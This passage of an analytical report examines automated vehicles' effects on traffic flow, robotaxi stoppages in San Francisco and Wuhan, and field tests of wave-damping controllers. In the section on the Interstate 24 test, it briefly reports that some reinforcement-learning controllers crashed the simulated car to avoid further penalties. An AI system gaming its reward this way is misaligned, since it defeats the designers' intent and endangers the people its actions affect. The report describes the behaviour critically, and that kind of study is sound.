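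Lyu and colleagues then ran the same drivers round a simulated ring road at different densities. With settings taken from the two higher speeds, peak flow rose with the share of automated cars. But once the road was too crowded for peak flow, fully automated traffic had the lowest flow of the mixtures plotted, whichever speed the settings came from. The larger jam spacing between automated cars probably explains part of this, since an extra 2.5 m adds half a second to the headway at 18 km/h. Such cars could delay the start of a motorway queue but then make it slower to clear.

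The low-speed part of this result is better supported, because Hu and colleagues found the same with Waymo cars alone. At higher speeds, they found that the difference shrank but did not reverse. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the short gaps at higher speeds may partly reflect the fact that those recordings came from motorways. Much of the ACC data comes from experiments in which the testers chose the gap setting, often the shortest one, so it may be a poor guide to the gaps that owners use.

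The data are scarcest for human drivers following automated cars at motorway speed. The average desired speed fitted for humans following automated cars was only 49 km/h, with a standard deviation of 10 km/h, so the simulations at 108 km/h must rely on very few drivers at that speed or on extrapolation.

### Slow waves and grouped cars

Lyu and colleagues used the same fitted settings to calculate whether single followers amplify speed changes, and then whether platoons of 100 vehicles do, with 100 random versions of each mixture.

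| Speed | Followers that amplify some disturbance | Growth along the platoon in the worst mixtures | Shortest period that typically grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 km/h | 57% to 67% | 3.5 times | 1 minute |
| 72 km/h | 27% to 53% | 1.4 times | 9.5 minutes |
| 108 km/h | 14% to 24% | less than 1.05 times | 26 minutes |

(The ranges in the second column cover the four pairings. The growth figures are 95th percentiles, so 5% of platoons did worse.)

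Automated followers were more likely than human drivers to amplify oscillations at the two higher speeds, but at 36 km/h both often did. Oscillations grew most where automated cars were numerous and drove one behind another, since similar cars tend to amplify the same ones.

The researchers described grouping with a number that is 0 for random order and 1 for complete separation. If half the cars are automated and randomly mixed, the car behind an automated one has a 50% chance of being automated too. With a grouping of 0.2, the chance is 60%. With 80% automated cars and a grouping of 0.6, it is 92%. On the ring road, slow traffic in that last mixture formed long, continuous bands that moved backwards at 11 km/h. With 20% automated cars spread widely apart, the bands were more broken and moved at 6.6 km/h. Each result comes from a single run, and the traffic density also differed, so the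 comparison is only an illustration.

A lane reserved for automated cars would group them in this way. It would carry more traffic at speed, but could sustain that flow only if the cars damped disturbances. Lyu and colleagues recommend improving how cars respond to speed changes instead of lengthening the gaps between them. In the stability theory, the choice is likewise between stronger gains and longer gaps.

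The growth is mild. A factor of 3.5 over 99 followers is about 1.3% per car, while the seven identical ACC cars on a test road amplified a slowdown by 23% per car. Lyu and colleagues also assumed an instant response, which favours stability. A four-second segment can't contain an oscillation that lasts a minute, so the growth of slow waves is a prediction of the fitted model and has not been observed in these recordings. The researchers say that detecting such waves requires long recordings and long platoons.

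Most of the "automated behind automated" segments probably come from ACC platoons, since no Waymo clip has two Waymo cars in it. If so, the finding about grouped cars is mainly about cruise control and may not apply to a street full of robotaxis. This may also be why Hu and colleagues, who studied only Waymo cars, found that automated followers were unstable less often than human ones. In Zhao and Yu's own data, also from ACC cars, two individual vehicles could differ more than the automated and human averages did, so any single conclusion about "automated vehicles" is doubtful.

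### The driver behind

If human drivers follow an automated car more closely than they follow one another, they recover some of the space it wastes. Findings differ on whether they do. Hu and colleagues found that drivers left less space behind automated cars in queues, but found no significant difference in headway or response time while moving. Wen and colleagues (2022) used the same Waymo data and found shorter headways, steadier driving and longer times to collision behind automated cars, according to the summary in *MetaFollower* (2024).

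Lyft's recordings also show shorter headways behind automated cars. *Beyond behavioural change* divided up the data and ran simulations to test explanations other than people trusting the automated car or taking advantage of it. It found that three mechanisms together produced the reduction, and that uniform, stable driving was important for reliably shorter headways.

In the driving-simulator study *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), the share of following time that people spent less than one second behind the vehicle ahead fell from 13.9% to 7.7% when more of the lorries were automated. The share fell because people were behind a lorry more often, and they leave more room behind lorries. The average alone is misleading because people did not change how they followed any given type of vehicle.

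Studies agree more closely that traffic behind an automated car can be smoother. Lu, Tan and Zhang, in *Analysis of the impact of automated vehicle on the car-following behavior*, found that human drivers behind Waymo cars kept a steadier speed and did less environmental harm, while their safety was unchanged. The Waymo cars varied their speed less, so the drivers behind had less to react to. This benefits other road users and could partly offset the drawback of the long gap on streets where human drivers would otherwise speed up and brake repeatedly.

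### Cutting in

A long gap also encourages other drivers to cut in, as happened with the Dutch seven-car platoon. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) searched 25,906 Waymo scenes for *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* and found 706 cut-ins ahead of the Waymo car and 3,172 ahead of other cars nearby. These counts don't show whether drivers cut in more often ahead of a Waymo car than ahead of another car, because each scene has one Waymo car and many others.

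Drivers left a median gap of 7.6 m when cutting in front of a Waymo car and 9.6 m when cutting in front of a human driver. The difference remained among cut-ins at similar speeds (7.5 m and 9.3 m). Gaps were under 10 m in 68% of cut-ins ahead of Waymo cars and 52% of those ahead of human drivers. But gaps under 5 m were less common ahead of Waymo cars, at 9% compared with 14%.

Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that some drivers exploit a car that they know will yield. They cite a field experiment in which people accepted smaller gaps in front of an automated vehicle, and a theoretical argument that other drivers learn to go first when a car always gives way. But their own data fit another explanation at least as well, that drivers accepted less room because they were about to pull away and could do so safely. In 91% of the cut-ins ahead of a Waymo car, the gap was not closing, usually because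 the driver moving in was going faster. The paper presents the larger speed difference as a higher closing speed, but the gap grows when the car in front is faster.

The measurements also need some caution, because the median smallest distance during the manoeuvre is given as 12.1 m, which is impossible if the median gap partway through it was 7.6 m.

After another vehicle cut in, the Waymo car typically slowed by 2.4 km/h within two seconds, compared with 1.4 km/h for a human driver. One such slowdown has little effect, but frequent ones could start waves of slowing traffic when the road is busy.

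### Whether people take more risks

Closer following and tighter cut-ins could make driving near automated cars more dangerous. Hu and colleagues found that human drivers behind Waymo cars spent 0.28% of the time in situations that count as dangerous on both of two common measures, compared with 0.19% behind other human drivers. The first figure comes from only 274 short clips, so a handful of encounters could account for the difference.

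*Behavioral adaptation in mixed traffic* (2026) reports that a higher share of automated cars may lead certain types of driver to decide and drive more aggressively. Defensive drivers did not change their behaviour significantly in either scenario studied. If this holds on real roads, the effect of adding automated cars will depend partly on the mix of human drivers.

Crash records are more reassuring. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared driverless Waymo cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo cars 40% less often per mile, and Waymo cars ran into others 91% less often. The researchers judged from written reports which Waymo incidents people would normally have reported to the police, so the figures may be somewhat inaccurate. Still, if drivers do follow Waymo cars more closely, it has not led to more rear-end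 crashes than human-driven cars suffer, and fewer crashes mean fewer blocked lanes.

### Old recordings and missing traffic

The Waymo clips that Hu and colleagues used date from 2019 or earlier, when the company was still testing on a small scale. Waymo has since changed its software and expanded to thousands of cars. A current robotaxi might keep shorter gaps or respond sooner, and drivers who now see one every day may no longer stop close behind it out of curiosity. Someone would need to repeat the measurements on recent recordings to find out whether the 10 m queue spacing and 2.4-second response still apply.

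Newer clips alone would not show how much delay a driverless car causes. Its sensors detect only a few nearby vehicles, as Zhao and Yu note, while a traffic wave it starts may grow for a kilometre behind it. Cameras along a whole road could follow the wave, but they would capture few automated cars and usually could not identify them. Researchers have therefore had to calculate the effect on traffic from data on pairs of cars, which requires assumptions.

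## Driverless cars that stop in traffic

A driverless car that stops in the only open lane obviously delays the traffic behind it, while the delay from a long following gap is hard to measure. Stopped driverless cars have held up buses, fire engines and an ambulance in San Francisco. In Wuhan, China, about 100 robotaxis stopped on the roads in a single evening.

### Why the car stops where it is

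When a Level 4 car cannot or should not finish its trip, it must bring itself to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The car can do this by parking on the hard shoulder or by stopping in its lane. Stopping in the lane is much easier to engineer because it needs little more than working brakes. To pull over, the car has to find a free space, check the traffic beside it and steer across, possibly while still affected by the fault that ended the trip.

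A driverless car may also stop when nothing has broken. If its software cannot determine how to proceed, the car can request advice from remote assistance staff and wait for a reply. US Senator Markey (2026) investigated these teams and found that policies, standards and staff qualifications vary widely between companies.

Waiting is usually the safest choice for the passengers on a slow street, but it may not be on a fast road, where another driver may hit the stationary car from behind. In either case, the people behind bear most of the delay, which grows with every minute the operator takes to respond.

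### The delay from a 15-minute stop

Suppose a street with two lanes in one direction can carry 1,800 vehicles an hour, and 1,200 an hour arrive. A driverless car then stops in one lane for 15 minutes. Drivers have to merge into the other lane to pass it, which cuts capacity to 800 an hour.

During the stop, 400 more vehicles arrive per hour than get through, so after 15 minutes the queue is 100 vehicles long. Once the car moves, the street can clear 600 more vehicles per hour than arrive, and the queue disappears in another 10 minutes. The queue lasts 25 minutes and averages 50 vehicles, for a total delay of about 21 vehicle-hours. About 500 drivers are delayed, by two and a half minutes on average and five minutes at most.

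In general, if demand is *q*, normal capacity *C*, reduced capacity *r* and the stop lasts *t* hours, then

total delay = (*q* − *r*)(*C* − *r*)*t*² / (2(*C* − *q*))

as long as *q* is between *r* and *C*. The table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Change to the example | Longest queue | Time to clear afterwards | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 vehicles | 10 min | 21 vehicle-hours |
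| Stop lasts 2 minutes | 13 | 1.3 min | 0.4 |
| Stop lasts 30 minutes | 200 | 20 min | 83 |
| 1,600 vehicles an hour arrive | 200 | 60 min | 125 |
| The car blocks both lanes | 300 | 30 min | 113 |
| 700 vehicles an hour arrive | none | – | none |

The total delay to traffic grows with the square of how long a car is stopped, so an operator that takes 30 minutes to free a car causes four times as much delay as one that takes 15.

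The formula leaves out the effects of a queue long enough to reach another junction. At 7 m per vehicle, 100 vehicles in two lanes stretch back 350 m, which in many cities is far enough to block a junction and delay drivers who weren't going to use the street. Drivers who turn off to avoid the queue reduce the delay there but may add to it elsewhere.

### Early complaints in San Francisco

In 2022 and 2023, San Francisco officials complained that cars from Waymo and from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, were stopping in traffic and obstructing fire crews. The city could not limit the fleets, because California regulates them. In 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo to run a commercial service with no limit on its area, hours or number of cars, and passed a companion resolution for Cruise.

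San Francisco asked the commission to put both decisions on hold. It also applied for a rehearing, arguing that many driverless cars operating at once without restriction could cause significant environmental harm, and that the commission had broken the law by not assessing this. Cruise withdrew its driverless cars later that year because one had dragged a pedestrian, not because of the stoppages.

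These early complaints are hard to compare with later incidents because the commission did not define a reportable "stoppage event" until 2024. The term means a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside assistance.

### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation left nearly a third of San Francisco without power, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026) told the commission that these requests rose far above their usual volume at about 5 p.m. Staff took longer to answer, and some cars waited at junctions.

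The timeline combines Waymo's filing, the city's account in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), and the mayor's messages as reported in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation, where a Waymo car is blocking traffic, and have to move it |
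| 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 17:00 | Requests to remote assistance begin to outrun the staff |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car, which delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
| 17:43 | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew on its way to a fire in Chinatown |
| 17:46 | Mayor Daniel Lurie messages Waymo about the blocked crew |
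| 17:53 | The dispatcher is still on hold |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives more reports of stopped cars than at any other time that day |

A remote assistance team can develop a queue, as a road can. A hypothetical team of 20 assistants, each answering one request a minute, can handle 1,200 an hour. If 1,500 requests arrive each hour, 300 will be waiting after an hour, and the next car to ask will stand at its junction for 15 minutes. This is why a system can cope for hours and then fail quite suddenly. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives said there were about 70 remote assistants, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Even if all 70 had been on duty and had handled only that city's cars, each would have had 12 to look after.

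Suspending the service did not clear the streets. Waymo let passengers finish their trips, and the empty cars probably still had to cross dark junctions to return to a depot. Some cars also blocked one another. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society suggests that clearing them may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately.

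Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops that met the commission's definition. Over 96% of these ended when the car drove on by itself. Staff or first responders had to retrieve the rest, which SFCTA, the county transportation authority, puts at 63 or more. (Its summary of the hearing also describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops. Many cars stopped more than once.)

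Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If all 1,593 recorded stops had been at dark signals, the rate would have been roughly one stop for every four or five crossings. The true rate was lower, because the recorded stops also include cars held up by ordinary congestion.

The most important missing figure is how long the stops lasted. If each had blocked a lane on the example street for two minutes, together they would have caused about 590 vehicle-hours of delay. At 15 minutes each, the total would be about 33,000. The 96% figure does not show how long the stops lasted, because a car that eventually drove on may have waited for three minutes or for forty. At first Waymo treated even the number of stops as confidential and would not release it. At the hearing, its representatives declined to say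 how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

City officials found 42 separate reports of driverless cars causing trouble between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved stopped cars blocking public transport vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. SFMTA believes these figures are a serious undercount because staff were busy with the emergency. It also accepts that the effect of the cars is hard to separate from that of the power cut, which would have jammed many streets anyway.

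Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a whole area as blacked out so that its cars send fewer requests. It also told the city that it had trained more hotline staff and begun to rank problems by urgency. State officials later asked for its procedures for keeping passengers safe during disruptions. Waymo supplied them in May 2026, according to Huneycutt (2026), a manager at the commission.

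The hotline had already been slow during an emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls to it, lasting 38 minutes in all, and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message. In December they made 31 calls totalling more than two and a half hours, most of it on hold.

### Wuhan and the lost data link

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, part of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped across Wuhan. Police began to receive reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global (2026). Reuters (2026) reported that a traffic police officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more, while *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published 100 days later by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives 80 to 100. Some stopped on ring roads and other main roads, where drivers hit several of them from behind. Police reported no injuries.

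One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that his 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. He could open the doors but stayed inside because of the fast traffic next to the car. The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded. If Lu's account is right, the car was physically able to move out of the way and could have done so much earlier with a better fallback.

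Police blamed a "system failure". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the cars had probably lost contact with Baidu's servers, because a fault in the driving software was less likely to stop so many at once. The 凤凰网 article gives the same cause and adds that the lost connection triggered each car's minimal-risk stop. But Baidu had not published a cause or described a fix by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), so this explanation is the most likely one but remains unconfirmed.

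Stopping is a defensible response when one car loses its connection, but 100 cars stopping together can close main roads across a city. Analysts quoted by TechNode (2026) suggested that the designers of the "safe stop" may not have allowed for many cars stopping at once.

Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service for about four months and returned in August, at first in outer districts with simpler traffic. Bloomberg News reported in April that China had also stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars. China resumed issuing them in July. A draft national standard completed in June would require a car's onboard system to handle a poor connection or a failure of remote assistance. This would directly address the apparent cause, but a car that can drive without a connection could still stop in a bad place.

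### Flat batteries on the Fourth of July

San Francisco's next mass stoppage came on 4 July 2026, when crowds leaving a fireworks display at the Golden Gate Bridge filled the roads around the Presidio, a large park nearby. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the jam, and some ran out of power and had to wait for a tow truck, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). There was no power cut in the city and, as far as is known, the cars did not lose their connection.

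Witnesses saw Waymo cars stand still for up to 20 minutes, and crews needed several hours to remove them all, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). One resident spent two hours in traffic, but the crowd would have caused a long jam even without the robotaxis. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the Waymo cars added to the delay.

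An electric car uses far less power standing still than driving, so the cars that ran out of charge had probably entered the area with little left. If so, Waymo's management of the fleet was more at fault than the driving software. The date and place of the fireworks were public, and dispatchers could have kept low-charge cars away. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that Lurie took the matter up with state officials.

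### Blocked emergency vehicles

An ambulance held up for 40 minutes counts as two-thirds of a vehicle-hour in the delay formula, the same as any other vehicle. Someone could die because of the delay, so emergency vehicles need separate treatment.

When a driverless car blocks a fire crew in San Francisco, the firefighters first try hand signals. If these fail, they speak to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If the company's staff cannot move the car remotely, they may release it to the firefighters, who drive it away. Each step takes people away from the emergency. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved during the power cut, but the city's records show at least four such incidents.

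On 8 July 2026, the head of the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), wrote to every developer of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with first responders. The agency had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. It said these were not rare exceptions, and called developers to meetings by the end of the month to present solutions.

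The letter gives no number of incidents and names no company, though The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* argues that the details point to Waymo, which has the largest American fleet. *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* (Leong, 2026) reports that emergency officials from cities including San Francisco and Austin had told regulators that driverless fleets, particularly Waymo's, were "backsliding". More cars on the road would produce more incidents even if each car drove as well as before, so only the number of incidents per mile could show whether the software had got worse.

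### Single faults and shared causes

Most of the failures NHTSA described involve a car misreading what is in front of it. In May 2026, two Waymo cars sat at a traffic light for 50 minutes while a queue built up behind them, according to a driver whose video appears in Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’*. Such a fault can be annoying, but it usually affects one street. The operator can send someone, and other drivers can take another route.

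In a common-cause failure, one event disables many units that otherwise work independently. Suppose each of 829 cars has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being stuck at any moment. If the faults are independent, fewer than one car is stuck on average, and the chance that ten or more are stuck at once is about one in 50 million. But a lost data link or an overloaded assistance team can stop dozens of cars within minutes, however reliable each car normally is.

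Mass stoppages also cause more delay per stopped car. Queues from nearby stops can merge, drivers have fewer clear streets to divert to, and the company's recovery crews can't reach all the cars at once. If a city's fleet grew fivefold, a similar failure could stop five times as many cars, and the total delay could grow more than fivefold if the extra cars used the same streets.

The two types of failure are not sharply separate. Every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so a single programming error can appear in all of them, but it causes trouble only where a car meets the situation that triggers it. A power cut creates that situation at hundreds of junctions at once. Human drivers face the same unlit traffic lights, but each decides independently when to go, without waiting for an answer from a shared office.

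Because better driving software would not remove every shared cause of stoppages, operators also need spare remote staff, a fallback that works without a connection, and a rule for withdrawing cars before the assistance team falls behind. Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after requests for assistance began to exceed what its staff could handle. SFMTA wants the state to require companies to have emergency plans that scale with fleet size and to test them in exercises with the city.

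### How operators defend their record

Waymo's main defence is that its cars crash less. Michael Magee, who handles its government relations in California, told the March hearing that in San Francisco its cars had 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers. Baidu's Robin Li has likewise described Apollo Go's safety record as about 10 times that of human drivers (Gasgoo, *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately*, 2026).

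A driverless fleet that crashes less often than the human drivers it replaced could stop in traffic fairly often and still cause less delay overall, because crashes block roads too. On the example street, a crash that closed one lane for 45 minutes would cause nearly 190 vehicle-hours of delay, as much as nine 15-minute stops or about 500 two-minute ones. The 88% figure isn't enough to tell whether this is true of Waymo's fleet, because it leaves out minor crashes, which are much more common and also block lanes.

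The crash record is also a poor excuse for failures that Waymo could have avoided without driving less safely. It could have answered the emergency hotline quickly with more staff, and planned ahead to keep cars with low batteries out of a crowd. The confirmation requests are harder to judge, because a car that crosses a dark junction without confirmation may save everyone time but could also hit someone. Waymo's remedy is to give its cars information about area-wide power cuts, which should remove one source of uncertainty, but the company has not published how often the cars now request confirmation or whether crossing without it is equally safe.

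Operators can also point to the distance their cars cover without trouble, which Waymo put at over 100 million miles in December 2025. A low rate of stops per mile suggests that an ordinary trip will go smoothly, but it is a poor guide to the risk of a mass stoppage, because one evening when many cars stop barely changes an average taken over months of normal driving. A city planning for an earthquake needs to know how many cars could stop at the same time and how quickly the company could move them.

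Human drivers also block lanes when their cars break down or they double-park, and a delivery van left in a lane for 15 minutes causes the same delay as a robotaxi in the same place. But a van driver is often nearby and can be told to move, and someone whose engine fails can sometimes steer to the kerb or get help pushing the car there. This can shorten the stop, and how long stops last affects total delay more than how often they happen.

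A fair comparison would need the minutes each type of vehicle blocks a lane per mile driven, and the traffic on the street at the time. Waymo reports its stops to the state but claims confidentiality for the details, so San Francisco cannot see where they happened or how long they lasted. The city's emergency and transport records were never designed to measure such delays, and people call the city only about stops they think are worth reporting.

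## Field tests of controllers designed to calm traffic

Better software should be able to prevent the stop-and-go waves that poorly designed software can create. Researchers have tested this with real cars, first with one controlled car on a small circular track and later with about 100 on an American motorway. The single car clearly calmed the traffic on the track. The motorway results suggest a similar effect but are much harder to interpret.

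### One controlled car on a ring

In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) repeated Sugiyama's ring experiment with software able to control the speed of one of the cars. In each run, 21 or 22 cars drove around a 260 m single-lane circle, with about 12 m of road per car, including the car itself. The researchers told the other drivers to behave as if in rush hour and to catch up whenever a gap opened, so that they wouldn't smooth out the traffic themselves. A camera at the centre tracked every car, and a device plugged into each one recorded its fuel use.

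A wave formed in all three runs, between 55 and 161 seconds after the start. The researchers let it continue for at least 45 seconds before they began to control the one car.

A car in a traffic wave repeatedly speeds up and slows down around an average speed. With this method, the car instead drives steadily at that average, covering the same distance in the same time with much less braking. The gap ahead grows when the car in front speeds up and shrinks when it slows, while the cars behind follow a steady vehicle.

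In one run, an observer outside the ring chose the speed, and a controller called FollowerStopper held it whenever the gap allowed. If the car ahead was going at the same speed, the controller began to slow its own car at a gap of 6 m and commanded a stop at 4.5 m. These distances grew when its car was closing in on the one ahead. For example, if its car was doing 27 km/h and the car 12 m ahead was doing 16 km/h, the controller would command about 21 km/h.

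In another run, a trained driver did the same job by hand, holding 14 mph and then 16 mph. In the remaining run, the software chose its own target speed, which was the car's average over the previous 38 seconds, roughly one lap. When the gap to the car ahead exceeded 7 m, it aimed slightly above that average to catch up.

The table compares the period just after the wave formed with the best period under control.

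| | FollowerStopper | Trained driver | Software using its own average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in speed | −81% | −50% | −55% |
| Hard braking, events per car per km | 8.6 to 0.1 | 9.5 to 2.3 | 9.7 to 2.5 |
| Fuel use, litres per 100 km | 24.6 to 14.1 | 21.8 to 17.0 | 29.0 to 20.9 |
| Throughput | +14.1% | +9.8% | −2.5% |

Choosing the best period makes the effect look larger. Over the whole time FollowerStopper was on, average fuel use was about 33% lower than in the wave and throughput was about 5% higher. In the best period, fuel use was 43% lower.

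The effect depended heavily on the car's chosen speed. At 23 km/h the wave weakened, but slightly fewer cars got round than before. At 27 km/h the wave almost disappeared. When the observer raised the speed to 29 km/h, which was faster than the traffic could go, the car caught up with the car ahead and had to brake, and the wave came back.

The evidence on fuel and braking is strong because the wave also returned when control ended. When the trained driver resumed ordinary driving, fuel use rose to 21.6 litres per 100 km, almost exactly its earlier level.

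The throughput gains are less convincing. In the FollowerStopper run, throughput was higher after the controller was turned off, at 2,133 vehicles an hour, than at any time with it on. The drivers may have been going faster by then, although that period also included some time before the wave had fully returned. In the run where the software used its own average, the ring carried 2,160 vehicles an hour before the wave formed, but only 1,711 after the controller had removed most of the wave.

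### Why a ring flatters the result

On a circular track, the traffic behind the controlled car is also the traffic ahead of it, so by calming its followers the car eventually calms its leader. Any disturbance it fails to remove returns to it. On a motorway, the car cannot affect the traffic ahead and has one chance to damp each wave. *Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022) describes ordinary automated cars as influencing the traffic behind them without feedback on the result. It proposes that connected cars also respond to the vehicles behind them, which would restore some of the feedback that a circular track provides.

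A controller can also find the right speed more easily on a ring. In one lap, the car passes through every part of the wave, so its average speed over the lap is close to the average for all the traffic. On a motorway, conditions a kilometre ahead may be quite different from those the car has just driven through.

The experiment had no second lane either, so no other car could enter the gap. This gap can be large at motorway speed. If the car ahead varies its speed by 10 km/h above and below the average once a minute, the gap to a follower that holds the average speed varies by 53 m.

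The ring also held a fixed number of cars, so throughput rose whenever average speed did. On a motorway, a bottleneck ahead often determines how many cars get through. Smoother traffic upstream still saves fuel, but it raises the flow only if it prevents or reduces the capacity drop. One controlled car in 21 is just under 5% of the traffic, and for all these reasons that share may not be enough on a real road.

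### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

The CIRCLES consortium, a group of American universities working with Nissan and Tennessee's transport department, ran the motorway test from 14 to 18 November 2022 (Vanderbilt University, *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed*). Recruited drivers joined the morning traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville and repeatedly drove a set route. Most of their cars were Nissan Rogues, though INFORMS (2023) also lists Toyota and Cadillac models. The fleet ran more than one controller. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-documented one, a learned controller used on the Nissans.

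A central server suggested a target speed for each part of the road using commercial traffic data, which were about three minutes old and gave one average speed for all lanes over stretches of 500 to 800 m. Software in each car then adjusted two settings of its ordinary ACC, the maximum speed and the time gap (about 1.2, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds). The ACC still did the accelerating and braking, so its safety functions kept working.

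A neural network chose the settings. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which software tries many actions and gradually favours those that earn a higher score. In the training simulation, the controlled car followed a lead car that replayed a speed recording from Interstate 24, and 24 simulated human drivers followed the controlled car.

The choice of score changed how the car behaved. Early versions counted only the controlled car's own fuel use and comfort. Some of these controllers crashed the simulated car to avoid further penalties, and others saved fuel for that car but none for the traffic as a whole. The next version counted the fuel used by all 25 cars, and overall fuel economy rose by 20%. This version also planned further ahead and had more information about the leader, so the new score may not explain the whole improvement. The result is still what one would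 expect of an externality, because a score that covers only the controlled car does not reward helping the drivers behind.

The version that counted all 25 cars kept the largest gap the rules allowed, so the team added a penalty for long gaps. The final version was also penalised for deviating from the server's target speed. The table shows its simulated effect on all traffic when 4% of cars used it. The ranges cover two versions of the server software.

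| Simulated traffic | Fuel used per mile | Throughput | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow traffic at a bottleneck | −3% | +15% | +9% |
| Stop-and-go wave | −17% to −23% | +2% to +3% | −2% |
| Free flow | almost no change | +2% | almost no change |

### What the motorway test found

Tennessee had just installed 276 cameras along this 4.2-mile stretch of road. They recorded nearly every vehicle and, unlike a car's own sensors, could follow a traffic wave along the road. But the software that turned the video into vehicle paths often lost track of cars, and the average path lasts only 18 seconds.

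The test had no good baseline. On Monday, more than 80 Nissans ran their standard ACC. On Tuesday, bad weather kept the main fleet off the road. The learned controller ran on Wednesday, when the server was offline for about ten minutes, and on Thursday, when the server responded slowly or not at all. Friday was the only day the full fleet ran with the server problem fixed.

Because traffic varies so much from day to day, Jang and colleagues compared vehicles on the same mornings according to their distance behind the nearest controlled car. Those close behind one had steadier speeds and burned less fuel than those further back. On Friday, among vehicles travelling below about 83 km/h, speeds and accelerations varied less within 300 m of a controlled car than between 300 and 600 m. On a plot of speed against acceleration, the closer vehicles filled a region about 16% smaller.

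Successful damping would produce this result, but there are other possible explanations. Vehicles close behind a controlled car were also slower on average. Jang and colleagues attribute this to the controlled cars holding back to open gaps. It could also arise because all cars are closer together in slow traffic, so being close to a controlled car is partly a sign of congestion.

The lower speed also makes the fuel result harder to interpret. The team estimated how fast each vehicle was burning fuel at each moment from its speed, its acceleration and the slope of the road, and compared those rates. Fuel per kilometre would be a fairer measure, because a slower car usually burns less per second even if it uses just as much per kilometre.

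Comparisons between days add little evidence. Jang and colleagues report that speeds varied less on Friday than on Monday or Tuesday, but the caption to their Friday speed chart describes the variation as higher than on Tuesday. They call their findings preliminary and acknowledge that nobody can know how traffic would have moved without the controlled cars.

Later accounts are more confident but do not resolve this problem. BrainAI Pro's *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of a post by the Berkeley researchers, gives energy savings of 15% to 20% for traffic around the controlled cars, not for the whole motorway. In *Optimal Control of ODE Car-Following Models* (2025), Alanqary, Bayen and colleagues write that the test demonstrated that automated cars can reduce instability, though Bayen also worked on the test. Zhao and Yu, who did not work on it,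 wrote in the same year that even with these data the effect of automated cars on traffic remained poorly understood, because so few cars are automated.

The controlled cars account for only about 1% of the recorded data, which covers both directions and includes quieter hours. Their share of westbound rush-hour traffic was therefore higher, but it may still have been below the 4% in the simulations. A stronger test would switch the controllers on and off at random times over many similar mornings. The cars and drivers would then stay the same, and differences in weather and demand would average out.

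### Stronger gains and faster response

The CIRCLES controller worked through each car's existing ACC. Carmakers can change the car-following rule itself, and according to the stability theory, they could improve it by making the car respond more strongly to speed differences and with less delay.

In *Multianticipation for string stable Adaptive Cruise Control and increased motorway capacity*, Donà, Mattas and colleagues (2022) modelled a typical ACC car using values that several teams had measured: gains of 0.13 (*k*₁) and 0.4 (*k*₂), a time gap of 1.75 seconds and a delay of 0.75 seconds. By their equations, this car enlarges a speed oscillation with a 25-second period by about 12%. Raising both gains by 50% reduces the worst growth to about 4%. Halving the delay as well brings the car to the edge of string stability without a longer gap, so capacity stays the same.

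These figures are calculations, but the earlier road test with Openpilot supports the general point. In that test, a faster throttle and brake controller damped speed changes that a slower one amplified. Other road users need no new equipment, but the maker needs faster sensors, brakes or software, and has to accept a vehicle that reacts more to noise and rides less gently.

### Gaps that change with speed or traffic

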